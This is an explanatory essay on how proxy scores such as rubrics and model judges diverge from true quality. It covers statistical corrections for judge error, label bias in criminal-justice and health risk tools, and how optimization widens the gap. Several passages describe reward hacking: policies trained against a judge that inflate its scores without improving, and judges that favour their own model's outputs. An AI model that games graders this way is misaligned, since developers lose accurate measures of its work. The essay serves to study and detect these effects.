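Replies A and B get the same score, although B would mislead the tenant on the only question they asked. Each criterion contributes to the score independently, so good advice about letters makes up for a wrong deadline. Giving the deadline more weight would help, but the other criteria would then count for less even when the deadline is right.

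Suppose reply C also tells the tenant to stop paying rent until the deposit comes back, which could lead to an eviction. C still scores 100% because no criterion covers this advice. It would also score 100% if it buried the deadline in three thousand words or gave a different deadline further down, as long as the judge found the correct one.

Real rubrics are longer, but they have the same weakness. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a benchmark of 65 research questions with an average of 14 criteria each. Core findings have a weight of 3, supporting points 2 and optional details 1, but only 14% of the criteria are core findings. An answer that missed every core finding but met all the other criteria would therefore score about 77%. *RubricCraft* (2026) points out that a rubric score is a share of the available points, so a model with an average of 85% hasn't necessarily succeeded at 85% of its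 tasks.

Longer lists and expert authors reduce the problem of missing criteria. For *PRBench* (2025), experts in law and finance wrote criteria, weighted from −10 to 10, that were supposed to cover every aspect of a perfect response. Other experts then reviewed the rubrics and agreed with 93.9% of the judgments behind them. But the reviewers marked each criterion as valid or invalid, which is a better way to find bad criteria than missing ones. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, names weighing, judgment and persuasiveness as qualities that criteria fixed in advance may fail to capture.

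Rubrics can also be too strict. If a rubric's writer has only one good solution in mind, the criteria may describe that solution and fail an equally good alternative, much as a test that requires a particular function name can fail correct code.

### How much does the rubric help?

In *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), a model compared 2,000 pairs of search result sets. It agreed with human verdicts 68.7% of the time without a rubric and 79.3% of the time with one. Removing the negative criteria reduced agreement to 72.8%, the largest drop from removing any one component. Giving every criterion the same weight reduced it only to 79.0%. The paper concludes that each component is effective, but a difference of 0.3 points on 2,000 pairs is weak evidence that the weights improved agreement.

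*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that judges of written answers were about as reliable with only the official answer (0.888) as with the full rubric (0.880). This doesn't contradict the search study, because search results have no official answer to compare them with. Reliability measures consistency, so the judges could have been equally wrong in both cases.

However, Pombal and colleagues found that judges favored their own outputs more on negative criteria than on positive ones in HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with more than 48,000 criteria. GPT-5 scored its own outputs about 4 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would explain. The study used a majority vote of five other models as the reference, so this figure measures disagreement between models and may differ from GPT-5's error against physicians' verdicts.

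The choice of judge can matter far more than that. *MeditronFO* (2026) used two other models to grade OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on HealthBench. Gemma-4-31B's scores were 6.9 points higher than those OpenAI had published on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on its hard subset, but 6.4 points lower on a subset of criteria that physicians had agreed on. Qwen3-30B-A3B's scores were 16.3 points higher than OpenAI's on the full benchmark and 27.4 points higher on the hard subset. Yet on a separate set of physicians' verdicts, agreement between Gemma and individual physicians was slightly higher than agreement among the physicians themselves (0.698 against 0.672).

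## How can the gap be estimated with a sample of trusted labels?

A developer who suspects that a grader is too lenient can have experts check some of its verdicts. Usually, the grader scores every output and experts score a random subset. The experts' verdicts serve as reference labels, which the developer trusts more than the grader's, though they can be wrong too. The average difference between the two sets of verdicts on the subset is an estimate of the proxy gap.

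Suppose a model judge accepts 50% of 100,000 answers, and experts check 300 of them:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: correct | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Experts: incorrect | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The judge accepted 150 of these answers and the experts accepted 100, so the estimated gap is 50/300, or 16.7 percentage points. A different random 300 would give a slightly different figure. The judge's verdict minus the experts' is +1 for 60 answers, −1 for 10 and 0 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.45. The standard error is therefore 0.45/√300, or 2.6 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 22 points. Four times as many labels would halve the interval's width.

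The experts have to choose the answers at random, which OpenAI didn't do in its audit of SWE-bench Verified.

### Working back from the judge's error rates

The same 300 answers show that the judge has a sensitivity of 90/100 = 0.9 and a specificity of 140/200 = 0.7. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these two numbers to correct a judge's raw score, with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The answers that a judge accepts are a mixture of correct and incorrect ones:

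raw rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.5 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.2/0.6, so the raw 50% becomes 33%. The judge's raw scores are too high for models that are right less than 75% of the time and too low for better ones, so subtracting the same 16.7 points from every model's score would be a mistake.

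The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts minus the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the other numbers. If J is zero, the judge accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often, so no formula can recover the true rate from its verdicts.

The confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend combines three sources of uncertainty: the limited number of answers judged, the estimate of the judge's sensitivity and the estimate of its specificity. Judge verdicts are cheap, so a developer can collect enough to make the first source negligible, but the other two shrink only with more expert labels. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 expert labels, the 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval that did not account for the judge's errors almost never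 contained it, except at a few true rates where those errors canceled out.

The number of labels needed depends on the case. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. But the raw score in that example is 30%, which the judge would give to a model that is never right, so the interval extends below zero and that part is cut off. With a raw score of 50%, their variance formula gives an interval 21 points wide for 200 labels split evenly between correct and incorrect answers. Narrowing it to 10 points takes about 880 labels. They also propose labeling ten answers of each kind first and then concentrating on the kind that adds more uncertainty, which would reduce the 880 to about 750.

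### Adding the average error to the raw score

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, doesn't use the judge's error rates at all:

estimate = average proxy score on all cases + average of (reference label − proxy score) on the labeled cases

In the example, this gives 50% − 16.7% = 33.3%, as before. Because the formula uses only averages, it also works for rubric scores and other grades that aren't just yes or no.

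PPI requires the labeled cases to be representative of all the cases, which random selection ensures. The Rogan–Gladen correction can instead use labels from another set of answers, even one with a different share of correct answers, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both sets.

When the labels do come from a random subset, PPI is more precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples its variance is lower than that of the Rogan–Gladen correction for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. They also studied a tuned version, PPI++:

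estimate = average reference label + λ × (average proxy score on all cases − average proxy score on the labeled cases)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value is closer to 0 when the judge is worse, and in the example it is about 0.53. If the judge happened to accept 54% of the labeled answers but 50% of all answers, the labeled ones were probably a little better than average, so PPI++ would lower the experts' figure by 0.53 × 4, or about 2 percentage points.

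Their formulas give the number of random labels needed in the example for a 95% interval 10 points wide, if judge verdicts are unlimited:

| Method | Expert labels needed |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 730 |
| Expert labels alone | 340 |
| PPI | 320 |
| PPI++ | 230 |

A developer who used the Rogan–Gladen correction would need twice as many labels as one who ignored the judge. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem and work out when their method beats expert labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even when the true rate is 50%, the most favorable case. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

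Even PPI++ gains little from a weak judge. Chen and colleagues estimated how often Chatbot Arena users preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using a random tenth of the human votes (between 40 and 50) and a model's verdicts on the rest. The average 90% interval was 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the Rogan–Gladen intervals ruled out very little. But applying the usual formula for a proportion to the human votes alone gives intervals only about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judges' verdicts seem to have added nothing useful. These judges had a J between 0.14 and 0.46.

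Correcting each model's score can also make a ranking worse. When GPT-4.1 judged six models, its raw scores put them in the right order in 86% of Lee and colleagues' trials. Corrected scores did so in only 46%, because each correction added noise from a small set of labels. But when Gemini-3-Flash was the judge, correction raised the share of trials with the right order from 0% to 37%.

The Rogan–Gladen correction is therefore attractive mainly because the judge's measured error rates can be reused. If those rates never changed, a developer could measure them once with a thousand labels and then correct the scores of any number of models.

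### An improvement that did not happen

Suppose the developer trains the policy against this judge, and the raw score rises from 50% to 63%. The share of correct answers is still one third, but the incorrect answers are now more like the ones the judge tends to accept, so its specificity has fallen from 0.7 to 0.5. The raw rate is 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 63%. If the developer reuses the old error rates, the corrected score is (0.633 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 56%, and the developer would report a 22-point improvement that did not happen.

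The next table compares this case with one in which the policy actually improved and the judge's error rates stayed the same. Both corrections use the 300 labels from before training.

| Policy | True rate | Raw rate | Old Rogan–Gladen correction | Old PPI correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Better answers, same specificity | 60% | 66% | 60% | 49% |
| No better answers, lower specificity | 33% | 63% | 56% | 47% |

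Lee and colleagues say that their estimator remains unbiased under distribution shift, unlike PPI and other methods. The middle row illustrates the conditions in their simulation, which varied the share of correct answers in the labeled set and kept the judge's error rates fixed. There the Rogan–Gladen correction is right and an old PPI correction is wrong. In the bottom row the error rates change, and the Rogan–Gladen correction does worse because dividing by J magnifies the change. Lee and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their result may fail if length, style or prompt type affects the judge differently in the two sets. All of these can affect judges, and training can change length and style, so someone optimizing against the judge can't rely on the claim.

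Error rates can differ greatly even between ordinary models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
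| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using shared error rates made the wrong answer more extreme. With separate error rates, the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, and its interval missed the true value.

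Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between models before applying the same correction to them, but warns that finding no difference isn't enough to justify doing so. On math questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma significantly behind, by 8.9 points.

Similar trouble arises when developers carry a correction from one subject to another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) compared several ways of adjusting judges' confidence for a new subject. The only one that did harm assumed, as Lee and colleagues do, that nothing had changed except the share of correct answers. Using the same number of labels on the new subject gave the best results.

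After optimization, it is therefore safest to collect new reference labels on the optimized policy's outputs. In the bottom row, a new random sample would give a specificity of 0.5. The Rogan–Gladen estimate would then be (0.633 + 0.5 − 1)/0.4 = 33%, and PPI would also give 33%. If training continues, the developer has to check again. These repeated checks use up most of the labeling that reusing error rates would save, so PPI++ is usually the better choice once every policy needs its own labels.

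A small sample can at least show whether an old correction still works. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use the starting policy's outputs to fit a curve that converts judge scores into expected reference labels. For each new policy, they then test whether the average difference between the reference labels and the converted scores is zero. If it isn't, the developer should recalibrate or decline to report a score. They distinguish this failure from a change in the prompts, because the policy's answers can change in ways that affect the judge even when the prompts stay identical.

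On 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, the original curve worked for three ordinary policies but overrated a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test detected this error. The results show that a correction can sometimes remain accurate when the policy changes. They are weaker evidence about optimized policies, because none of the policies tested was trained against the judge and an unhelpful one is easy to detect. The reference labels also came from another model, GPT-5.

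Such a test needs a larger sample to find smaller errors. In the bottom row of the table, 100 new labels would put the true rate at 33%, give or take about 9 points, which is enough to reject the reported 56%. But a sample of that size could easily miss a false improvement of 5 points.

### Errors that cancel in the average

A correction can be right on average and wrong for every kind of answer. Suppose half of the original policy's answers are long and half are short, and a third of each are correct. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers whatever their length, but it accepts 50% of incorrect long answers and only 10% of incorrect short ones:

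| | True rate | Specificity | Raw rate | Corrected with overall error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 33% | 0.5 | 63% | 56% |
| Short answers | 33% | 0.9 | 37% | 11% |
| All answers | 33% | 0.7 | 50% | 33% |

The overall figures match the original example, and the corrected average is exactly right. But a developer who used the correction to compare long and short answers would think the long ones were five times as likely to be correct.

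If training then leads the policy to write only long answers, its raw score rises to 63% and its corrected score to 56%. This is the same false improvement as before, even though the judge scores long answers the same way it always did. Using separate error rates for long and short answers would have prevented it, and Lee and colleagues suggest such a refinement. But this works only if the developer knows which features matter, and it needs more labels, because dividing 300 labels between two equal groups makes the margin of error for each group about 40% wider.

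*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) tries to correct judges' probabilities for many groups at once, including some that nobody has listed. Its judges compare two answers and estimate the probability that people will prefer the first. The method uses multicalibration, which requires these probabilities to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection, not only overall. For example, when a judge gives a probability of 80%, people should prefer the first answer about 80% of the time in each group. A correction program takes the judge's probabilities and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ, looks for kinds of comparison where the probabilities are consistently too high or too low, and adjusts them.

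The paper tested the method on five preference datasets. The method reduced the worst group's error by a median of 64% for groups defined by the order of the answers, 60% for groups defined by length, and 46% for groups defined by whether an answer came from the judge's own model family. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 points. Telling the program which groups to check reduced the remaining error for length by about a third.

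These results required far more labels than the earlier examples. The largest dataset has 73,900 comparisons, and the method used four fifths of them to fit the correction. On the smallest, with 709 comparisons, the method only matched the accuracy of the best alternative. According to the paper, the guarantees are also weaker for rare groups, and the method can miss a bias if the numerical summary doesn't capture the pattern of errors.

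### Checks before choosing a correction

All of these methods can fail if the labeled sample is unsuitable. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe a set of checks that Meta uses to decide whether a proxy needs correcting and which correction is appropriate:

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Do the labeled cases resemble the whole population? | Reweight them, or collect better labels if the mismatch is too severe |
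| Does the proxy track the target case by case? | Recalibrate its scores, or replace it if it ranks cases badly |
| Does the proxy give the right average? | Apply PPI |
| Is the relationship stable across settings, such as countries or past experiments? | Adjust for the usual difference, and widen the intervals if it varies |

The order matters because each step relies on the labeled cases. Darmon and colleagues also prove that applying PPI to an already adequate proxy increases the expected squared error, because the correction adds noise without removing bias.

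One of their cases shows what can happen when the sample isn't random. Meta wanted to know what share of accounts on a messaging platform were scams. Experts had labeled about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, but the labeled ones came from a review queue full of suspicious accounts. In the labeled sample, 31.9% were scams. Giving more weight to the kinds of accounts that were underrepresented in the sample, so that it resembled the platform, lowered the estimated share to 3.0%. Meta altered the published figures slightly for confidentiality.

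One candidate proxy gave a share of 13.9%. PPI lowered that to 10.7%, still more than three times the reweighted figure of 3.0%, because its correction came from the same unrepresentative accounts. The reweighted figure isn't reliable either, since a small number of accounts had most of the weight. After reweighting, the three candidate proxies detected only 17% to 32% of scams, and Meta rejected all of them.

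A proxy can also be useful for some decisions even when it is poor for individual cases. Another team at Meta wanted to know how product changes affected unpaid bills, which take more than 60 days to show up. A model's early predictions were too noisy for individual customers, but in 23 of 27 comparisons from past experiments, the predicted effect had the same direction as the real one. The team now uses the predictions to decide whether a change helps or hurts, and waits for the real data when it needs to know by how much.

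## How can the gap be estimated when the target is never observed?

All of these corrections need trusted labels. Nobody has them for reoffending, because records can't distinguish a defendant who commits an undetected crime from one who commits none. Helpfulness can be just as hard to check. An expert can look up whether a chatbot gave the right deadline, but it may take years to learn whether its advice about a marriage did any good. Researchers can still say something about the gap in these cases, but they have to replace the missing labels with an assumption.

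### Asking offenders and victims

One approach is to find a separate measurement whose errors have different causes. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) uses two national surveys to estimate the offenses missing from arrest records. Surveys contain errors too, but a respondent's answer doesn't depend on whether the police made an arrest.

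They used records from Harris County, Texas, for 1992 to 2012 to calculate the scores that four risk tools would give to 10,000 people. Black people scored slightly higher than White people of the same sex and age band who had similar arrests for each type of offense.

Next, they estimated what share of each type of offense leads to an arrest, separately by age, sex and race. They used a survey that asks people about their own behavior for drug offenses and driving under the influence, and the victimization survey for violent, sexual and property crimes. Dividing a group's arrests by this share gives its number of offenses. For example, if a group had 100 arrests for drug use and 5% of such offenses led to an arrest, its members committed 2,000 of them.

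People who had never been arrested, and so weren't in the records, committed some of those offenses. The parameter λ is the share committed by people who were in the records. That leaves 1,900 unrecorded offenses to assign to them if λ is 1, and 900 if λ is 0.5. Zilka and colleagues assigned these at random within each group, making people with more arrests for the same offense more likely to be assigned one. A second parameter, ω, controls how much those arrests affect the likelihood.

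Finally, they repeated the comparison, matching people on their total offenses instead of their arrests. The table gives the average Black score minus the average White score, as a percentage of each tool's range. The last two columns assume that the arrest rates for Black people are two or five times the survey estimates.

| Tool | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated offenses | Black arrest rates ×2 | Black arrest rates ×5 |
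|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 14.2 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 9.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 8.6 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 | 11.3 | 18.2 |

The gap grows because the tools count arrests. If police catch one person more often than another for the same conduct, the first person gets a longer record and a higher score, and matching people on arrests hides the difference in policing.

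The choice of tool affected the gap more than the choice of λ or ω, except in the comparison between Hispanic and White people, where the results varied a lot with both parameters. The victimization survey had too few Hispanic offenders to estimate their arrest rates.

Zilka and colleagues tried only higher arrest rates for Black people, because a smaller disparity would not increase the harm. That is reasonable for a worst case, but it leaves out the lower half of the plausible range. They also applied national arrest rates to a single county. In a place like Memphis, where police make few arrests for assault and most offenders are Black, the gap for violent crime could be smaller or even reversed. The surveys also leave out prisoners and destitute people. And if people with a drug arrest are more willing to admit to drug use, the estimated arrest rate is too high and the number of hidden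 offenses too low. The study is good evidence that comparisons based on arrests can hide a racial gap in scores, but its estimate of the gap's size is weak evidence.

### Three graders and no answer key

Another approach is to collect several imperfect labels for each case and infer their error rates from how often they agree. A latent-class model does this by treating the true answer as a hidden category that influences every label. The basic model assumes that the labels' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed.

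Take three graders, X, Y and Z, who mark the same answers as correct or incorrect. To keep the algebra short, let each grader be equally likely to err on correct and incorrect answers. If q is the probability that a grader is right, then for any two of them

2 × (share of answers on which they agree) − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1)

Suppose X and Y agree on 74% of answers, X and Z on 66%, and Y and Z on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2q − 1)² = 0.64, where q is X's accuracy, so X is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for Y and 70% for Z, all without an answer key.

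The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would make X right only 10% of the time. Reversed accuracies for all three graders would fit the data equally well. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) rule this out in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* by assuming that most graders do better than chance.

They also solve the general case, where a grader's sensitivity and specificity differ. If p is the share of correct answers, the covariance between two graders' verdicts is p(1 − p) times the product of their Youden's J values. The covariances give the graders' relative accuracy, and a similar quantity for all three verdicts at once gives p. Three yes-or-no labels have eight possible patterns, and the pattern frequencies supply seven independent numbers, exactly enough for the seven unknowns (three sensitivities, three specificities and p). Two labels supply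 only three numbers for five unknowns. In *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens*, a study of infected wounds, a model with two tests gave estimates that depended on where the fitting program started. The researchers got usable estimates only after they added a third test.

The method fails when graders share errors. Suppose three graders are each right 70% of the time. On half of the answers they all judge by length, which gives the right verdict 70% of the time. On the other half they err independently. Any two of them then agree on 79% of answers, and the formula puts their accuracy at 88%. If half of the answers are correct, this wrong solution reproduces the frequency of every pattern of verdicts exactly, so no test of fit would reveal the mistake. Adding a term for shared errors creates an eighth unknown. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe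 (2021) note in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* that such terms can leave too little information for a unique estimate.

Model judges share many of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer for each of the 1,000 items. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. With independent errors, it would have been right about 94% of the time. The standard latent-class method and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of that gap. Some of the errors may be defensible readings, because a third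 of the items came from those on which people disagreed most.

Asking one judge many times is worse, because its ratings are not independent. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge each of 250 answers ten times under three prompts. On the larger of their two datasets, ten ratings from one model carried as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones. A latent-class model that assumed independence underestimated the judge's total error in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. After they added a parameter for the correlation between ratings, 95% intervals for the share of correct answers and the rate of false acceptance contained the right value 90% of the time on the larger dataset. The corrected latent-class model needs at least five ratings per answer, and it still does badly when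 the judge can barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

The same idea works for labels that aren't yes or no. In *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes*, Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2021) took the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released from their study of extra-care programs and modeled health as a hidden quantity that influences eight measurements, including costs, chronic conditions and blood tests. Among patients with the same cost-based risk score, White patients had 0.96 fewer chronic conditions than Black patients. Adjusting that score for race reduced the difference to 0.58, and predicting the hidden quantity instead reduced it to 0.05. In the model, White patients' costs were also 22% higher than those of equally healthy Black patients, a direct estimate of the label bias in cost.

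But the number of chronic conditions was one of the eight measurements, so it isn't an independent check on the model. Total costs include avoidable costs, so the two almost certainly share errors.

### How wrong would the labels have to be?

When nobody can estimate the label's error, researchers may still be able to calculate how large it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis.

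Suppose police rearrested 40 of 100 released defendants, and a tool had rated 15 of the other 60 high-risk. Its false positive rate appears to be 15/60, or 25%. If 10 of those 60 reoffended without being caught, the true rate could be anywhere from 5/50, or 10%, if the tool had rated all ten high-risk, to 15/50, or 30%, if it had rated none of them high-risk.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, call such people hidden recidivists. They applied this reasoning to the claim that a given COMPAS score means the same chance of recidivism for Black and White defendants. For simplicity, they assumed the labels of Black defendants were correct and asked how many White defendants would have to be hidden recidivists for the claim to fail. It could fail if 4% were, depending on their scores, and would fail if 7% were, whatever their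 scores. Under a different statistical test, 20 hidden recidivists would be enough if they all had a score of 8.

The same analysis can also undermine a finding of bias. A tool built from Pennsylvania sentencing data appeared to overestimate the risk that White offenders would reoffend. This bias would disappear if 1,001 of the 31,607 White offenders had reoffended without being detected. They would make up 6.9% of the White offenders who reoffended.

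These thresholds are low for a label that misses more than half of the offenses in most categories of violent crime. But they apply to the difference between the groups, which is probably in one direction for drug offenses and in the opposite direction for robbery and assault.

The method also applies to graders. Suppose a model judge accepts 60% of policy A's answers and 55% of policy B's, and half of each policy's answers are bad. If the judge's acceptance rate for bad answers is 10 percentage points higher for A than for B, that difference alone accounts for A's lead. Differences of that size are plausible, given how much Mistral Large's accuracy varied between Gemma's answers and Qwen's.

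Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges. If 12% of White defendants were hidden recidivists, the AUC of COMPAS for White defendants could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84. Assuming that police miss the same share of recidivists at every score would rule out the extremes, but nobody can check that assumption against arrest data. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) warns that unrealistic assumptions can make a sensitivity analysis falsely reassuring. It recommends starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others one at a time to see which ones the result depends on. For judges of AI agents, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly recommends reporting a range instead of a single corrected score if the labeled sample doesn't cover the agent under test.

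### What should the label correlate with?

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check convergent and discriminant validity together, without a reference label. Researchers measure at least two constructs, each by at least two methods. Measures of the same construct by different methods should agree more than measures of different constructs by the same method.

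For example, people and a model judge might each rate replies for helpfulness and politeness. If the judge's helpfulness scores correlate at 0.4 with people's helpfulness scores but at 0.8 with its own politeness scores, the judge's helpfulness scores probably reflect a general impression more than helpfulness.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied this reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Whether two benchmarks both used a model as judge was a better predictor of how similar their results were than whether both were meant to measure the same concept. Rescoring four of the benchmarks with a different judge barely changed this finding, so it doesn't depend on one particular judge. But all the benchmarks with model judges concern safety, mostly whether models refuse requests, and this shared subject could explain some of the similarity.

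A simpler check is to change something that should be irrelevant and see whether the label changes. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found two that gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again but were strongly biased by the order of the answers. Repeating the question, as researchers do to test annotators' consistency, would not have revealed this bias.

For risk tools, Guerdan and colleagues recommend outcome cross-validation, in which developers train a model on one label and test it on others that experts consider reasonable. For example, they could train a model on costs and test it against patients' chronic conditions. Good results are reassuring only if the labels don't share errors.

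None of these checks measures the size of the gap, because a correlation ignores the overall level of the scores.

### When a decision changes the outcome and the label

So far, this section has considered only errors in the label. In courts and hospitals, people also act on predictions, and their decisions affect both what happens (the target) and what gets recorded (the label). Guerdan and colleagues represent this with a causal diagram, in which recorded facts, such as age, and unrecorded ones, such as a defendant's remorse, influence the decision and may also influence the outcome.

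When a judge detains a defendant, nobody sees what the defendant would have done if released (the selective labels problem), and detention could change how likely the defendant is to offend later. Arrest records also miss crimes. A survey of victims can help with the missed crimes but not with the other two problems. Ratings of a chatbot's replies are simpler in this respect, because the annotator's decision doesn't change the reply, so only the error in the label matters.

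The problems also interact. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, reexamined the data on extra-care programs, using cost to classify patients as high-need or not:

| Patients | Low-need patients whom cost marks as high-need | High-need patients whom cost misses |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 38% |
| Not enrolled | 37% | 39% |
| Enrolled | 64% | 13% |

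A likely reason is that enrolled patients get closer supervision, which costs money regardless of their health. The error rates for all patients are therefore badly wrong for enrolled ones. If half of the enrolled patients had high needs, using cost as the label would classify about 76% of enrolled patients as high-need. Correcting that figure with the error rates for all patients would put the true share at an impossible 154%.

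The proposed method uses separate error rates for each decision and gives more weight to the kinds of people who rarely received that decision in the past. In experiments that combined real and simulated data, models that corrected only for label error or only for the effect of the decision were unreliable. The full method assumes that the recorded facts include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, which is doubtful for bail.

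### Is every reference label another proxy?

A skeptic could object that these methods only check one proxy against another. Victims misidentify offenders, experts make mistakes, and a count of chronic conditions depends on who sees a doctor. The second proxy would then need its own check, and so on without end.

The objection is right that no reference label should be treated as the truth. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five medical tests in a population where half the people were infected. The reference test detected only 65% of infections, while the other tests correctly cleared about 90% of healthy people. If researchers assume that the reference is perfect, they count every infection it misses as a healthy person. With independent errors, the other tests would then appear to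 clear only about 76% of healthy people.

An imperfect reference can still be useful. In the earlier example, the judge's acceptance rate was 16.7 percentage points higher than the experts'. If the experts' own rate is within 5 points of the truth, the judge's real gap is between about 12 and 22 points, leaving aside sampling error. The experts only need to be accurate enough for that range to exclude zero, so nobody has to check their verdicts against an endless series of better experts.

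This reply depends on a reason to think that the reference's errors are small, or at least different from the proxy's. Often there is a good reason. A victim can report a robbery to a survey even if the police never found the robber, and a blood test doesn't depend on what the patient's insurance paid for. The reason is much weaker when one language model checks another, because both may be wrong about the same answers.

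## When does optimization widen the gap?

An estimate of the gap describes one policy, and optimization replaces that policy with another. Along the way the gap can grow and the target can fall. People often treat these as the same event, but they can come apart:

change in gap = change in average proxy score − change in average target value

Optimization raises the proxy score, so the gap grows whenever the target falls. The gap can also grow while the target rises. If the proxy score rises by 4 points and the target by 3, the gap grows by 1 point even though the outputs are better than before. The reported score is then further from the truth, which matters to anyone who relies on it, but it is overoptimization only if the target falls.

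### Independent noise

In the simplest case, the proxy equals the target plus independent noise. Let both follow a standard normal distribution across the starting policy's outputs, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-n then gives:

| n | Target value, selecting by the proxy | Gap | Target value, selecting by the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
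| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Quality and luck contribute equally to the spread of scores, so a high score is on average half quality and half luck. More generally, the target's share of the proxy's gain is the target's variance divided by the proxy's variance. If the noise had a standard deviation of 2, that share would be one fifth. Best-of-100 would then raise the target by 1.12 and leave a gap of 4.49 between proxy and target, but the target would still never fall.

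*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid typically overestimates the item's value. It is also the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who listed four mechanisms behind the law, call this one "regressional". A developer who saw the gap widening and stopped at n = 10 would give up about half of the improvement available at n = 1,000.

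### Errors with heavy tails

That result depends on the noise being normally distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of an error exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

An output can reach a score of 10 through different combinations of target value and error. If both follow a standard normal distribution, a target value of 5 and an error of 5 are about 70 billion times as likely as a target value of 0 and an error of 10. But if the error's probability density instead falls as 1/x⁴, the second combination is about 17,000 times as likely as the first, so the highest scores go to ordinary outputs with very large errors. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores eventually returns the average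 target value to its level before selection.

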